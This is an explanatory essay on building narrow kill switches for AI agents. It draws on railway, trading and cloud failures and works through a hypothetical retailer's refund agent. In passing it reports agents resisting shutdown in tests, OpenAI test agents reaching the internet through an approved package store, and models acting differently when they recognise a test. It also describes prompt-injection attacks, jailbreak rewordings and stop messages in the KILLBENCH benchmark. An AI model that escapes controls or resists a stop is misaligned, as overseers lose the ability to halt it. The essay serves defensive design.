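The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec shows how a narrow stop can shut down the intended machine and still cause a disaster. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the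 derailment and fire killed 47 people.

The firefighters had stopped the right machine in the approved way, but the parked train, though it looked safe, depended on a running engine. Transport Canada responded with rules on how to secure a train once it has stopped. Before suspending an agent, a deployer should look for similar hidden dependences, such as the refund agent's reliance on another agent's inspection reports.

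### What depends on the part that stops

On a railway, stopping one train endangers those behind it, since they share a track and signals admit only one train at a time into each stretch. Perez found an early safeguard in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. If a train stopped on the line, its rear guard had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and clip small explosive charges to the rail on the way. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If he saw no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal, so that stopping was the default when communication failed.

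As trains got faster, the guard had too far to walk. Crews could instead clip a wire across the two rails. The signalling system then marked that stretch as occupied and turned the signals protecting it to danger, without anyone further up the line having to make a decision.

Railways also learned to delay some stops. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to a platform where people can get off safely. Passengers still need to know that someone has heard them. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw little or no response, and found that the doors wouldn't open. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track.

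Railways also record the delays caused by false stops. Greater Anglia, a British operator, counted 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

Cloud companies face this kind of dependence too. Google groups its data centres into regions and splits each region into zones, so that services in a region can survive the loss of one zone. In October 2026, a power failure shut down one zone in the London region. Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers' work moved automatically to the neighbouring zones and overloaded them. Some services in those zones also kept calling components in the failed zone and waiting for replies. The disruption lasted just over six hours.

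An earlier failure was better contained within one region. In August 2026, maintenance on fibre-optic cables reduced the network capacity between data centres in Google's Oregon region, and automatic rerouting could not make up for the loss. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026), engineers moved traffic away from the damaged network, repaired it and brought the traffic back in stages, while the other regions kept working normally. Some services needed longer to clear their backlogs.

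Like these two failures, a deliberate stop sends work elsewhere. If the retailer suspends its refund agent and passes the cases to another agent or to three people in customer service, it needs to know how many cases they can handle.

### One faulty server out of eight

On 1 August 2012, a fault that began on a single server cost the American brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes in unusual detail how the firm failed to stop the fault. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

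Knight used an automated router to divide each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to the market. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched that function on, so orders carrying the flag switched it on again. Because of a change that Knight had made in 2005 and never tested, the old function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

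The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight could have made a perfect narrow stop at the start by disconnecting one of its eight servers, because the other seven were processing orders correctly. But its staff didn't know that. The unwanted trades went into an account that held positions from several sources, and nobody could quickly tell where the trades had come from. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned both the router and the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

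Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it, so the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which revived the old function on those servers too.

The earlier cost formula assumed that a missed stop doesn't speed up the harm. Knight's mistake did speed it up, because it spread the fault to the seven good servers. If Knight had only disconnected those servers, the eighth would have kept sending orders, but the harm wouldn't have sped up. This is a good reason to stop a suspect part before trying to repair it.

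Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the router kept running, although the final figure also depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares. The SEC doesn't estimate what disconnecting the whole router would have cost, but a morning without it would very likely have cost far less than $460 million. Because the losses were growing so fast, Knight should have used the broad stop first and looked for the faulty server afterwards.

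Knight could also have automated the decision to stop. The account that received the trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. One of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss. Knight evidently knew how to build a narrow automatic stop, but it hadn't put one on the router.

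### Cancelling one algorithm's orders

Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, headed *Kill functionality*, requires investment firms that use algorithmic trading to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. They must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. A firm that couldn't tell its algorithms' orders apart would have to cancel all of them to stop one algorithm.

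*Kill functionality* (2017), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains that a firm can meet the rule by combining switches and procedures across different systems instead of using a single switch, provided that one decision can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. In the trading software described in CQG's help page *Emergency Controls*, a user can cancel orders by trader, account, share or algorithm, can limit the request to buy orders or sell orders, and must then confirm it. The page shows that vendors can build such a stop, but not how well traders use it under pressure.

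Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, so cancelling them would not have reversed the completed trades, which were most of Knight's problem. When the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares that it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold short another $3.15 billion, which means it had sold shares that it didn't own and would have to buy later.

Trading venues have a kill function of their own under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reproduces. A venue can cancel a member's orders if, for example, the member has a technical fault and can't delete them itself, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. This gives the firm a second way to stop, one that doesn't depend on its own software. The retailer would want its payment provider to offer a similar backup for stopping payments.

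An exchange can also halt trading in one share or in the whole market, but either would have been a poor response to Knight's fault, which was inside one firm. Halting one share would have protected people trading that share while the router kept trading in up to 153 others. Halting the market would have stopped all the faulty trading, but the router normally accounted for only about 1% of trading in listed US shares, so nearly all the trading halted would have been harmless. Blocking Knight's orders would have stopped more of the faulty trading than halting one share, and much less of the harmless trading than halting the market.

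Halting trading in one share or across the market makes more sense when the cause is unknown or lies with many firms, because an exchange can see a price collapse without knowing whose algorithm is behind it. But this also stops people who need to sell from doing so. Cutting off a single firm can disrupt the market too, and ESMA recommends gradual procedures to limit that risk. If the firm supplies many of the offers to buy and sell, withdrawing them all at once could leave other investors with few people to trade with. ESMA doesn't estimate how often this happens.

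### A switch for one faulty path

Google had a narrow stop ready before its cloud service failed worldwide on 12 June 2025. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Ventrata's own systems were running, but some of its checkout orders and payments weren't going through.

The fault was in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's allowance. Google had added a new check on 29 May and installed it one region at a time, which should have confined any fault to the first region. But the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared in the database, and no such policy existed yet. One arrived on 12 June, with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all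 of them.

The engineers had prepared a "red button" that switched off the faulty path and left the rest of Service Control in place. Google reports roughly how long each step took.

| Time since the crashes began | What had happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were working on the incident |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and smaller regions were recovering |
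| About 1 hour | Google had posted its first public report |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large us-central-1 region had recovered |

This narrow stop succeeded, but it was slow. Three-quarters of the 40 minutes came after the engineers knew the cause. A company that measures only how quickly it finds faults would miss most of this delay.

The restart then took longer than the stop. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control started at once that they overloaded the database they all read. Software can avoid this by having each copy wait a random, growing interval before it tries again, but Service Control didn't. Engineers had to limit how many copies started and send some traffic to other databases.

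This matters for the earlier plan to switch off all 20 of the retailer's agents for half an hour and then restart 19. Nineteen agents are much easier to restart than a cloud region, but they would return to half an hour of waiting orders and questions, and might all use the same payment service at once. The retailer could bring them back a few at a time. It should also make sure its alarms don't depend on the system it switches off. Google's status page went down in the outage, and some customers lost the monitoring they would have used to see what was wrong.

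Google now plans for Service Control to "fail open", so that if a check breaks, requests still go through. This is probably the right safe state for an allowance check, since the worst result is that some customers use more than they should. It might not be right for a filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model. In February 2026, a change to a safety filter shared by all of Google's Gemini models caused errors across every Gemini model on its Vertex AI service for just under two hours, according to Google Cloud. Letting requests through unfiltered would have kept customers' businesses running, but it would also have allowed whatever the filter was there to prevent. A developer that plans to stop one kind of use with a filter has to decide in advance whether requests should be blocked or let through when the filter breaks.

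### Where agents differ

Most of this evidence comes from failures, because a narrow stop that works rarely gets an official report. Even so, the cases show the same three requirements. The unit has to be separable from the units that should keep running, someone has to decide beforehand what condition it should stop in, and operators have to be able to trace the harm to it. Knight had separate servers but couldn't trace the trades to the faulty one. At Lac-Mégantic, nobody had made sure that the parked train was safe with its engine off. Google's engineers could switch off one check, knew that the service could run without it, and traced the crashes to it within ten minutes.

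All of this is harder to arrange for agents. The retailer's 20 agents share a model and perhaps its faults, much as every region of Service Control shared the same bad data. Rolling out a new agent gradually may not reveal a shared fault that appears only with an input nobody has sent yet.

Plant designers can choose a safe state in advance because a plant does a limited number of things. A general-purpose agent might be halfway through almost any task when it stops. The deployer can make this more manageable by setting a safe state for each tool rather than for each task. For a payment tool, the safe state could be to hold every payment that has not yet gone out.

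Plants also have gauges, and a pressure reading above a threshold is a clear reason to stop. A single refund gives no comparable signal, but a deployer can set a limit on totals, such as the number of refunds per hour, and have the payment service block further payments once the limit is reached. This would catch a rapid series of bad refunds, but not a few large ones or many spread over a long period.

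Tracing and cancelling are easier in financial markets, where each order is a standard message that names a share, a price and a quantity, and the venue has a procedure for cancelling it. An agent's actions are much more varied. The retailer may be able to cancel a payment instruction, but there is no standard way to withdraw an email promising a refund. Separate identities for agents would help with tracing actions but not with cancelling them.

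The biggest difference, in Perez's view, is that an agent may resist the stop, while a train keeps moving only because of its momentum. Older industries have some experience of sabotage. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later named Triton, that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. But those attackers were outside the process they were sabotaging, whereas an agent that resists a stop is part of the process being stopped.

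Many agents are in one way easier to stop than the older machines, because pausing them doesn't create a physical hazard such as overheating or rolling downhill. A retailer can therefore stop a refund agent first and investigate later. When an agent controls something physical, stopping it also means deciding what the machine should do.

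## Building the means to stop into a system from the start

The retailer can pause its refund agent first and investigate later only if it has a way to pause that agent alone. Whether it does depends on choices someone made when setting the agent up, mostly about logins and permissions. These choices take little effort at the start and are awkward to change during an incident.

To see how much each choice matters, suppose the refund agent normally pays ten refunds an hour, day and night, at an average of £60. A fault then makes it pay one refund a minute, all of them bad.

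### An identity and a short list of permissions

The retailer should start by giving the agent its own identity, an account that nobody else uses. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants that identity to distinguish the agent from human users and other systems. If the refund agent logs in as "customer service", suspending the account also locks out the staff who would take over the agent's cases.

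The agent should then get only the permissions its task requires. The refund agent has to read orders and the warehouse's record of returned parcels, and request a refund to the card used for the order. It doesn't need to pay new accounts or change prices, and if it can't do those things, the retailer will never have to stop it from doing them.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical company that ignores this advice. The company connects its customer-support agent to another firm's scheduling software without reviewing what the software can reach. An attacker takes over the software, uses the agent to get into customer accounts, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, so stopping the support agent alone would no longer end the attack.

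In that example, the company also checks permissions only when the agent starts up. If the retailer did the same, withdrawing the refund agent's permission at ten in the morning would have no effect if the agent had been running since six. The payment service, or something in front of it, has to check permission at every request.

### How long a stopped agent keeps its access

An agent often proves its identity with a token that has an expiry time. A service that receives the token can check with the issuer that the token is still valid, or it can check only the expiry time. Checking only the expiry time is quicker and works even when the issuer is down, but a revoked token then keeps working until it expires.

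If tokens last an hour and the retailer stops the agent just after it collects a new one, the agent may keep its access for another 60 minutes. With five-minute tokens, it keeps access for at most five minutes. At one bad refund a minute, the worst case costs £3,600 with hourly tokens and £300 with five-minute ones. If the stop comes at a random moment, the average is half of that. These figures assume that the issuer refuses to renew the token. If someone revokes the token but leaves the account open, the agent can collect another.

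The NCSC recommends the shortest viable lifetime for credentials, but very short lifetimes make the agents depend more on the issuer. If the issuer fails for ten minutes, hourly tokens will run out for about three of the 20 agents, while five-minute tokens will run out for all of them. Shorter lifetimes would therefore make the retailer's deliberate stops faster but an accidental broad stop more likely. The extra traffic is a smaller problem, since 20 agents renewing every five minutes make 5,760 requests a day instead of 480, which is trivial for a computer. A reasonable compromise is to use five-minute tokens for the four agents that move money and hourly tokens for the rest.

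### A checkpoint outside the agent

The delay disappears if the agent never holds the payment credential. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests using proxies, programs that sit between an agent and a service, to add the credential to each request without showing it to the agent. If every tool call has to pass through a proxy, the retailer can also enforce its other rules there.

A £60 refund would go through the checkpoint as follows:

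1. The agent program sends a request to refund a particular order, along with the agent's identity.
2. The checkpoint looks up whether the agent is still active and may request refunds.
3. It compares the amount with the order and looks for a returned parcel in the warehouse's records.
4. It logs the request, adds the credential and forwards the request to the payment service.

To stop the agent, the retailer marks it as inactive, and its next request fails at step 2. The retailer can also restrict only some actions, for example by holding refunds for a person to review while the agent continues to read orders and answer shoppers.

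Step 3 would have caught the original fault, in which the agent refunded goods that nobody had sent back. Lu points out that checking one specific safety condition can be easier than doing the whole task. Here, the checkpoint only has to check whether the warehouse has scanned a parcel, not judge the shopper's complaint. It would miss a parcel that didn't contain the returned goods.

The agent must not be able to change the checkpoint. The trade publication TechTarget recommends keeping any kill switch outside the agent's reasoning and prompts. The off-switch game shows that some agents would have good reason to obey a stop command, so TechTarget goes too far in claiming that an agent able to ignore one will do so. But if the agent can't reach the switch, the retailer doesn't need to know whether its agent would obey.

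A checkpoint controls only what passes through it. If the refund agent still has an old password for the payment service, it can bypass the checkpoint. The payment service should accept requests only from the checkpoint, and the retailer should block the agent's other network connections unless it has approved them. The NCSC recommends this too, and where a fixed list of approved connections is too crude, it recommends manual approval for communications outside the agreed limits.

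Even an approved connection can be used in ways nobody intended. OpenAI let its test agents use an internal store of software packages, which could itself reach the internet to download more packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents made the store send internet requests on their behalf. A checkpoint that checked only whether the agents could use the store would have let them through. For this kind of problem, Lu proposes that several supervisors, either people or AI systems, assess the likely consequences of an action before it goes ahead. Lu acknowledges that this takes time and computing power, and that the supervisors may all make the same mistake.

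Automatic checks take much less time than human approval. Even if the checkpoint adds a tenth of a second to each tool call, a refund case with twelve calls takes only about a second longer. At two minutes each, approving all 240 of a day's refunds would take eight hours, a full-time job for one person. If one refund in twenty is over £200, approving only those would take 24 minutes, but small bad refunds would get through.

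The checkpoint can also break, and all 20 agents depend on it. The retailer has to decide what happens if it does, as Google did for its allowance check. It could block payments until the checkpoint is back but let the agent that writes product descriptions keep working. TechTarget raises the opposite failure, in which an agent loses contact with the system that controls it. The agent should then switch to a locked or limited mode, because otherwise a network fault could leave it running with no way to stop it.

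### Limits that work when nobody is watching

The checkpoint can also stop the refund agent before anyone notices a problem. Suppose the retailer sets a limit of 20 refunds an hour, twice the normal number. If the agent begins paying one bad refund a minute, the limit stops it within 20 minutes, and the retailer loses no more than £1,200.

The limit should then stay in force until a person lifts it. If it resets by itself every hour, the agent can pay 20 more bad refunds each time, which adds up to £28,800 a day.

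The retailer also needs a limit on the total value of refunds, to catch a few very large ones. Slow faults are harder to catch. An agent that pays ten good refunds and nine bad ones every hour stays just under the hourly limit and loses almost £13,000 a day. Adding a limit of 300 refunds a day would only reduce the loss to about £8,500, because the agent would take almost 16 hours to reach it. The daily limit can be set closer to the normal number of refunds than the hourly limit can, because busy and quiet hours partly cancel out over a day.

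TechTarget calls automatic triggers of this kind circuit breakers. It also recommends capping what an agent spends on the model itself, which would catch an agent that is stuck in a loop and running up the developer's bill without paying any refunds.

All these limits will sometimes stop honest work. In the week after Christmas, the shop could easily get more than 20 genuine returns in an hour. The limit does less harm if the checkpoint sends the extra refunds to staff instead of rejecting them.

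### Work that depends on the agent, and work it has started

Before suspending an agent, the retailer needs to know what else will stop working. For each workflow, it should record which agents take part, what they receive from each other, and what happens if an agent is missing. The entry for refunds would show that the refund agent relies on the inspection agent's reports, and perhaps that the finance team uses the refund agent's daily totals.

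Such a record soon goes out of date. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company sets up an agent to approve purchases, and over time other agents start relying on its output. The checkpoint's log can show new connections between agents if their messages pass through it, but the retailer will also have to ask people about uses the log misses, such as someone in finance copying the agent's totals into a spreadsheet.

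The retailer needs a second record, of the work each agent has started. Such a record is the basis of what Lu calls coordinated shutdown, which was designed for laboratories that test agents, though most of it would suit a shop. The system records every task an agent begins, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions each task uses, and stores the record where agents can't alter it. To stop an agent, a shutdown controller uses the record to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions that could restart the work. If a program is set to start when it loses the agent's signal, the controller has to disable that program before it stops the agent.

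A separate verifier then looks for anything still running, pending or able to get access. In an emergency, this check should come after the shutdown so as not to delay it. Lu also cautions that a successful check confirms only the conditions the verifier looked at.

Suppose the refund agent has scheduled a batch of payments for midnight and asked another agent to email 30 shoppers promising refunds. With the record, the retailer can cancel both without touching the supplier payments also due at midnight. Without it, the safe course is to clear the whole schedule. Either way, the retailer has to put right any emails already sent.

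Someone also has to take over the refunds. At six minutes each, 240 refunds a day take 24 hours of work, which fills a full shift for three people and leaves no time to clear a backlog. If the retailer can spare only one person, a simple program without an AI model could pay small refunds once the warehouse has scanned the parcel, and that person could handle the disputed cases.

In the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2022) required teams to build a fallback for any predictable failure they couldn't design out, and to document how long the fallback would take to bring into use. For unpredicted failures, teams had to document how long it would take to turn off a feature everywhere it ran, and how long it would take to roll back the entire system. A retailer could usefully document separate times for its own narrow and broad stops in the same way. Microsoft has since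 re-engineered the standard, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), so the 2022 version is better read as an example than as the company's current rules.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

Somebody still has to decide to use these controls when the automatic limits don't catch a problem. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set a rule for making that decision under uncertainty. Its programs monitor its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, and alert researchers and security engineers to dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

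The 30 minutes start when the alert reaches the responders. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the alert may take up to 30 minutes to reach them after the monitor detects something, so an hour could pass between detection and pause.

The best part of the rule is that it requires a stop when people are uncertain, so nobody has to prove that harm is happening. At Knight Capital, the technology team kept looking for the fault while the router kept trading. A rule like this would have forced them to disconnect the router, though half an hour would still have been far too long to wait.

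It depends on the alert going off. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that is an estimate made in hindsight. Fortune also notes that, according to research by Anthropic and others, a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its goals.

The right deadline depends on how much disruption a pause would cause. If the retailer waited 30 minutes before pausing its refund agent, it could lose £1,800. Pausing the agent immediately would make about five shoppers with genuine claims wait half an hour longer, so the retailer should pause first and check afterwards. Allowing time to check first makes more sense when a pause would interrupt a lot of good work, such as every payment the shop takes. OpenAI is working towards responses that vary with severity, with fully automatic shutdown for severe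 cases.

### Restarting and rehearsing

OpenAI's new procedures also specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The retailer should probably let more people stop the refund agent than restart it, because an unnecessary stop delays some refunds, while a premature restart can repeat the incident.

Before a restart, Lu requires a checked configuration and a review of any saved information that the agent will use again. If the refund agent's memory contains a note that boots don't need inspecting, a fresh copy of the agent that reads the note will make the same mistake. Even after the review, the retailer could at first limit the agent to five refunds an hour and run it only during the working day. The NCSC similarly suggests that organisations trying out autonomous agents may want to begin in office hours and extend to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

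The retailer should rehearse the stop before it needs it. An opinion piece, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has lost its access and stopped all activity. The drill should involve agents working together, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. TechTarget adds that drills should cover different kinds of failure, measure the response time and confirm that the credentials no longer work.

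To run a drill on the refund agent, staff could use test accounts to set up four refunds: one in progress, one in the payment queue, one scheduled for midnight and one delegated to another agent. They would then stop the agent without warning the people on duty. The drill succeeds if none of the refunds goes out and the other 19 agents keep working. Most descriptions of drills leave out the second condition, but without it a broad stop would always pass.

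The retailer would need to repeat the drill whenever it changed the agent's tools or permissions. Drills are good at exposing forgotten passwords and schedules that nobody cancelled. They are weaker evidence about a capable agent, which Lu warns may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### When all 20 agents share one key

Suppose the retailer did none of this and gave all 20 agents the same key, which is quicker to set up. The agent that writes product descriptions could then make payments, even though it has no reason to.

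| | Separate identities and a checkpoint | One shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the refund agent's access | Mark one agent as inactive | Revoke the key, which cuts off all 20 |
| Tracing a bad refund | The log identifies the agent | The log identifies only the shared key |
| Refunds already in the queue | Hold those that carry the agent's identity | Hold everything, or sort the queue by hand |
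| Restoring the other agents | They never stopped | Give each of the 19 a new key |
| If someone steals a key | The thief gets one agent's permissions | The thief gets everything |

If it takes an engineer ten minutes to give an agent a new key and restart it, moving the other 19 takes three hours and ten minutes. The engineer could do this before revoking the old key, so that the other agents hardly stop, but the refund agent would pay another 190 bad refunds, worth £11,400. Revoking the old key first would end the bad refunds sooner, but would leave the other agents idle for an average of 100 minutes each, or nearly 32 hours of lost work in total.

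The retailer may still have narrower options. It can shut down the refund agent's program if it runs separately, although any copy or helper with the shared key could keep issuing refunds. The payment service may also be able to refuse all refunds while still accepting customers' payments. The retailer should ask the payment provider whether this is possible before anything goes wrong.

A retrofit can be done in stages. Giving the refund agent its own key takes ten minutes on a quiet afternoon and probably brings more benefit than any later step. The other three payment agents could come next, followed by a checkpoint in front of the payment service. The remaining 16 agents could keep sharing a key that can't make payments. Revoking that key would be a nuisance because it would stop all 16, but the shop could still take money.

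### Ready-made kill switches

Deployers can also buy some of these controls. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. Microsoft describes identity and policy tools that let administrators block individual agents and require approval for irreversible actions.

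These products follow much the same design as the one above, but the descriptions come from the companies that sell them. MuleSoft claims its stop "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". This can be true only for credentials and connections the product controls. If the retailer connects 15 of its agents and forgets five, the product won't stop those five.

A convincing test would give an agent some delegated work, a scheduled payment and a second credential that the product doesn't manage. Someone independent of the vendor would then press the switch, and the test would measure how long the payment service keeps accepting the agent's requests. TechTarget says a kill switch should take effect in a fraction of a second, but a fast command is of little use if the payment service keeps accepting the agent's token for an hour.

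A company buying a kill switch could reasonably ask for outside testing, which a related safeguard has already undergone. Axios reports that the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched.

### Finding the agent to stop

Even with separate identities, the retailer may stop the wrong agent. The log shows which agent requested a refund, but not why. If the inspection agent reports that empty boxes contain boots, the refund agent's name will be on every bad payment. Stopping the refund agent ends the losses, which is enough for the first hour. But they will resume if the retailer restarts the agent without finding the cause.

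The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the records look legitimate, which delays detection. The retailer therefore needs more than a list of payments. The NCSC recommends collecting transcripts of what agents did alongside logs of access and network traffic, and preventing anyone from altering the logs where possible. An investigator could then see that the refund agent had acted on a false inspection report.

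Automatic monitors also miss problems. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests, monitors missed the same 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed those attacks for the test, so a simple refund fault may be easier to spot.

The checkpoint lets the retailer test a guess about which agent is at fault, so it doesn't have to be certain before acting. It can stop the refund agent and watch the payments for six minutes. If bad refunds continue, it can hold all refunds, and if money is still disappearing after that, it can hold every payment. By the earlier cost formula, the sooner the retailer would notice a wrong guess, the less sure it needs to be before trying the narrow stop.

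## Experiments on stopping harmful work and sparing useful work

The retailer can stop its own refund agent at a checkpoint outside the agent. It can't do this with agents that other people send to its website, perhaps to copy customers' details from a badly protected page, but it can change what those agents read. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether text on a web page can halt a harmful agent, and whether a harmless agent that reads the same text keeps working.

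### Stop messages on a web page

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web agents 550 harmful prompts on seven test websites. The prompts cover eight kinds of harm, including harassment, misinformation, collecting personal data and scanning a site for security holes. Models tend to refuse blunt requests, which would leave nothing to stop, so the researchers reworded each of 55 requests in ten ways that often get past refusals. They also ran 250 harmless tasks for comparison.

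The experiments compared four messages. The first is a human-written command to stop, and the second is a legal notice that cites computer-misuse laws. The third is a string of characters that an optimisation program chose because it made a small model refuse requests. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude for itself that its task is illegitimate. In every run with a message, the message was on the second page the agent opened.

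A harmful run can end in four ways: the agent refuses before it sees the message, halts as soon as it reads the message, halts after doing part of the task, or never halts. Only an immediate halt counts as a success for the message. Some models refuse so often that few runs reach the message, so Lee and colleagues also calculate the success rate among only those runs. If a model refuses 40% of the prompts before seeing the message and halts as soon as it reads the message in another 45%, this rate is 45/60, or 75%.

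On that measure, AutoGuard averaged 47.1%, the command 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. Results varied widely between agents. AutoGuard halted 98.11% of runs by an agent that used the model Grok-4.3 and could see images. Across all four messages, agents using GPT-5.2 halted 46.2% of the time and agents using Gemma4 only 8.9%. AutoGuard scored 16.4% and the command 7.7% against agents that had been told to ignore any stop message on a page, an instruction an attacker could easily add.

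Lee and colleagues ran the harmless tasks only on GPT-5.2. The table shows the results beside the share of all harmful runs in which the agent halted on reading the message, averaged over three kinds of GPT-5.2 agent.

| Message on the page | Harmful runs halted | Harmless tasks finished | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% | – |
| Direct command | 52.90% | 0.80% | 1.47 |
| Legal notice | 31.88% | 1.60% | 2.42 |
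| Optimised string | 6.12% | 48.39% | 4.95 |
| AutoGuard | 49.96% | 22.00% | 1.13 |

The command and the legal notice stopped almost all the harmless work. Of the messages that succeeded in stopping harmful work, AutoGuard disrupted harmless work the least, but it still reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by 56.7 percentage points. The optimised string spared more harmless tasks mainly because it stopped very few tasks of any kind.

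"Cost per kill" puts the two effects into one number:

cost per kill = (harmless success without the message − harmless success with it) / share of harmful runs halted

For AutoGuard this is (78.66 − 22.00)/49.96 = 1.13, so the success rate on harmless tasks falls by 1.13 percentage points for each percentage point of harmful agents halted. That trade is fairly even only if harmful and harmless agents are equally common. Suppose 1,000 agents visit the retailer's site and ten of them are harmful. At these rates, AutoGuard would halt five harmful agents and spoil about 560 harmless tasks, or 112 for every harmful agent halted.

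A message on one website is a broad stop within that site, because it acts on every agent that reads it, even though it leaves other sites alone. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the message only where harm concentrates, such as account settings, payment pages and bulk downloads. The retailer could then protect its customer records without turning away agents that compare the price of boots. But honest shoppers' agents also need the payment page and would still encounter a message there. A better message would take effect only if the agent's task was harmful, but Lee and colleagues leave open how to design one.

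The halting rates are upper bounds for these messages, since every agent that did not refuse on its own saw a message. Outside the test, an agent might never open the right page, or its program might cut the text before the model reads it. Lee and colleagues ran each combination of agent, message and prompt only once, so small differences such as 47.1% against 46.3% mean little. They measured whether agents halted, not whether halting prevented harm.

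KILLBENCH doesn't test revoked credentials or closed connections, which work regardless of what the agent reads. The 56.7-point loss therefore doesn't show how large a loss a narrow stop at a checkpoint would cause. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a stop should not depend on the agent's consent.

### Blocking one action and letting the agent continue

A company that runs its own agents can check each action before it takes effect. If it blocks one, it has to decide what happens to the agent next. Suppose a shopper's complaint contains a hidden instruction to send the refund to a stranger's account, an attack called prompt injection. The retailer could end the case, but then a shopper with a valid claim gets nothing. It could instead block the payment to the stranger, tell the agent that the account isn't allowed, and let it refund the original card.

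*ToolSafe* (2026) compares these two approaches. Guards that ended the run when they detected an injected instruction made agents safer, but the agents finished noticeably fewer harmless tasks. A guard that blocked the unsafe action and returned feedback made agents safer and also helped them finish more harmless tasks. This makes sense because the attack is usually only a small part of the agent's input.

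Researchers at the security company Check Point got a similar result, according to the Finnish trade publication ETN. In their experiment, offering an agent a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the dangerous action, and the agents finished their tasks nearly as often as agents with no guard. Check Point sells security products, and ETN gives no figures for the experiment, so *ToolSafe* is the better evidence for now. ETN also notes that the experiment took place in a research setting and didn't measure a commercial product's performance.

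Check Point would immediately and automatically stop an agent that an attacker has taken over. It reserves steering for what it considers the more common case, an agent that uses a forbidden tool or deletes files to finish its task when something gets in its way. But the two cases can look the same at first. A refund agent that tries to pay an unknown account might be confused or might be following a thief's instructions, and the checkpoint receives the same request either way.

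One way to handle this is to limit the agent's retries. In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, the guard returns each blocked action with a short explanation. If the agent uses up its attempts without proposing an acceptable action, the run ends. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a narrower last step, in which the guard permanently blocks only that tool call and sends a person the full history. For the retailer, the second design would send one disputed refund to staff with the agent's earlier attempts attached.

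Explanations might also help a misbehaving agent get around the guard. The guard described in *StepGuard* (2026) therefore asks the agent to reconsider without showing it the guard's reasoning.

Blocking one action can also leave the rest of an attack running. *AIRGuard* (2026) examines how attacks got past several defences. It counts 10 cases in one set of runs and 12 in another where a defence called ARGUS blocked part of an attack that still succeeded. A company that counted only blocked actions would have recorded these cases as successful defences.

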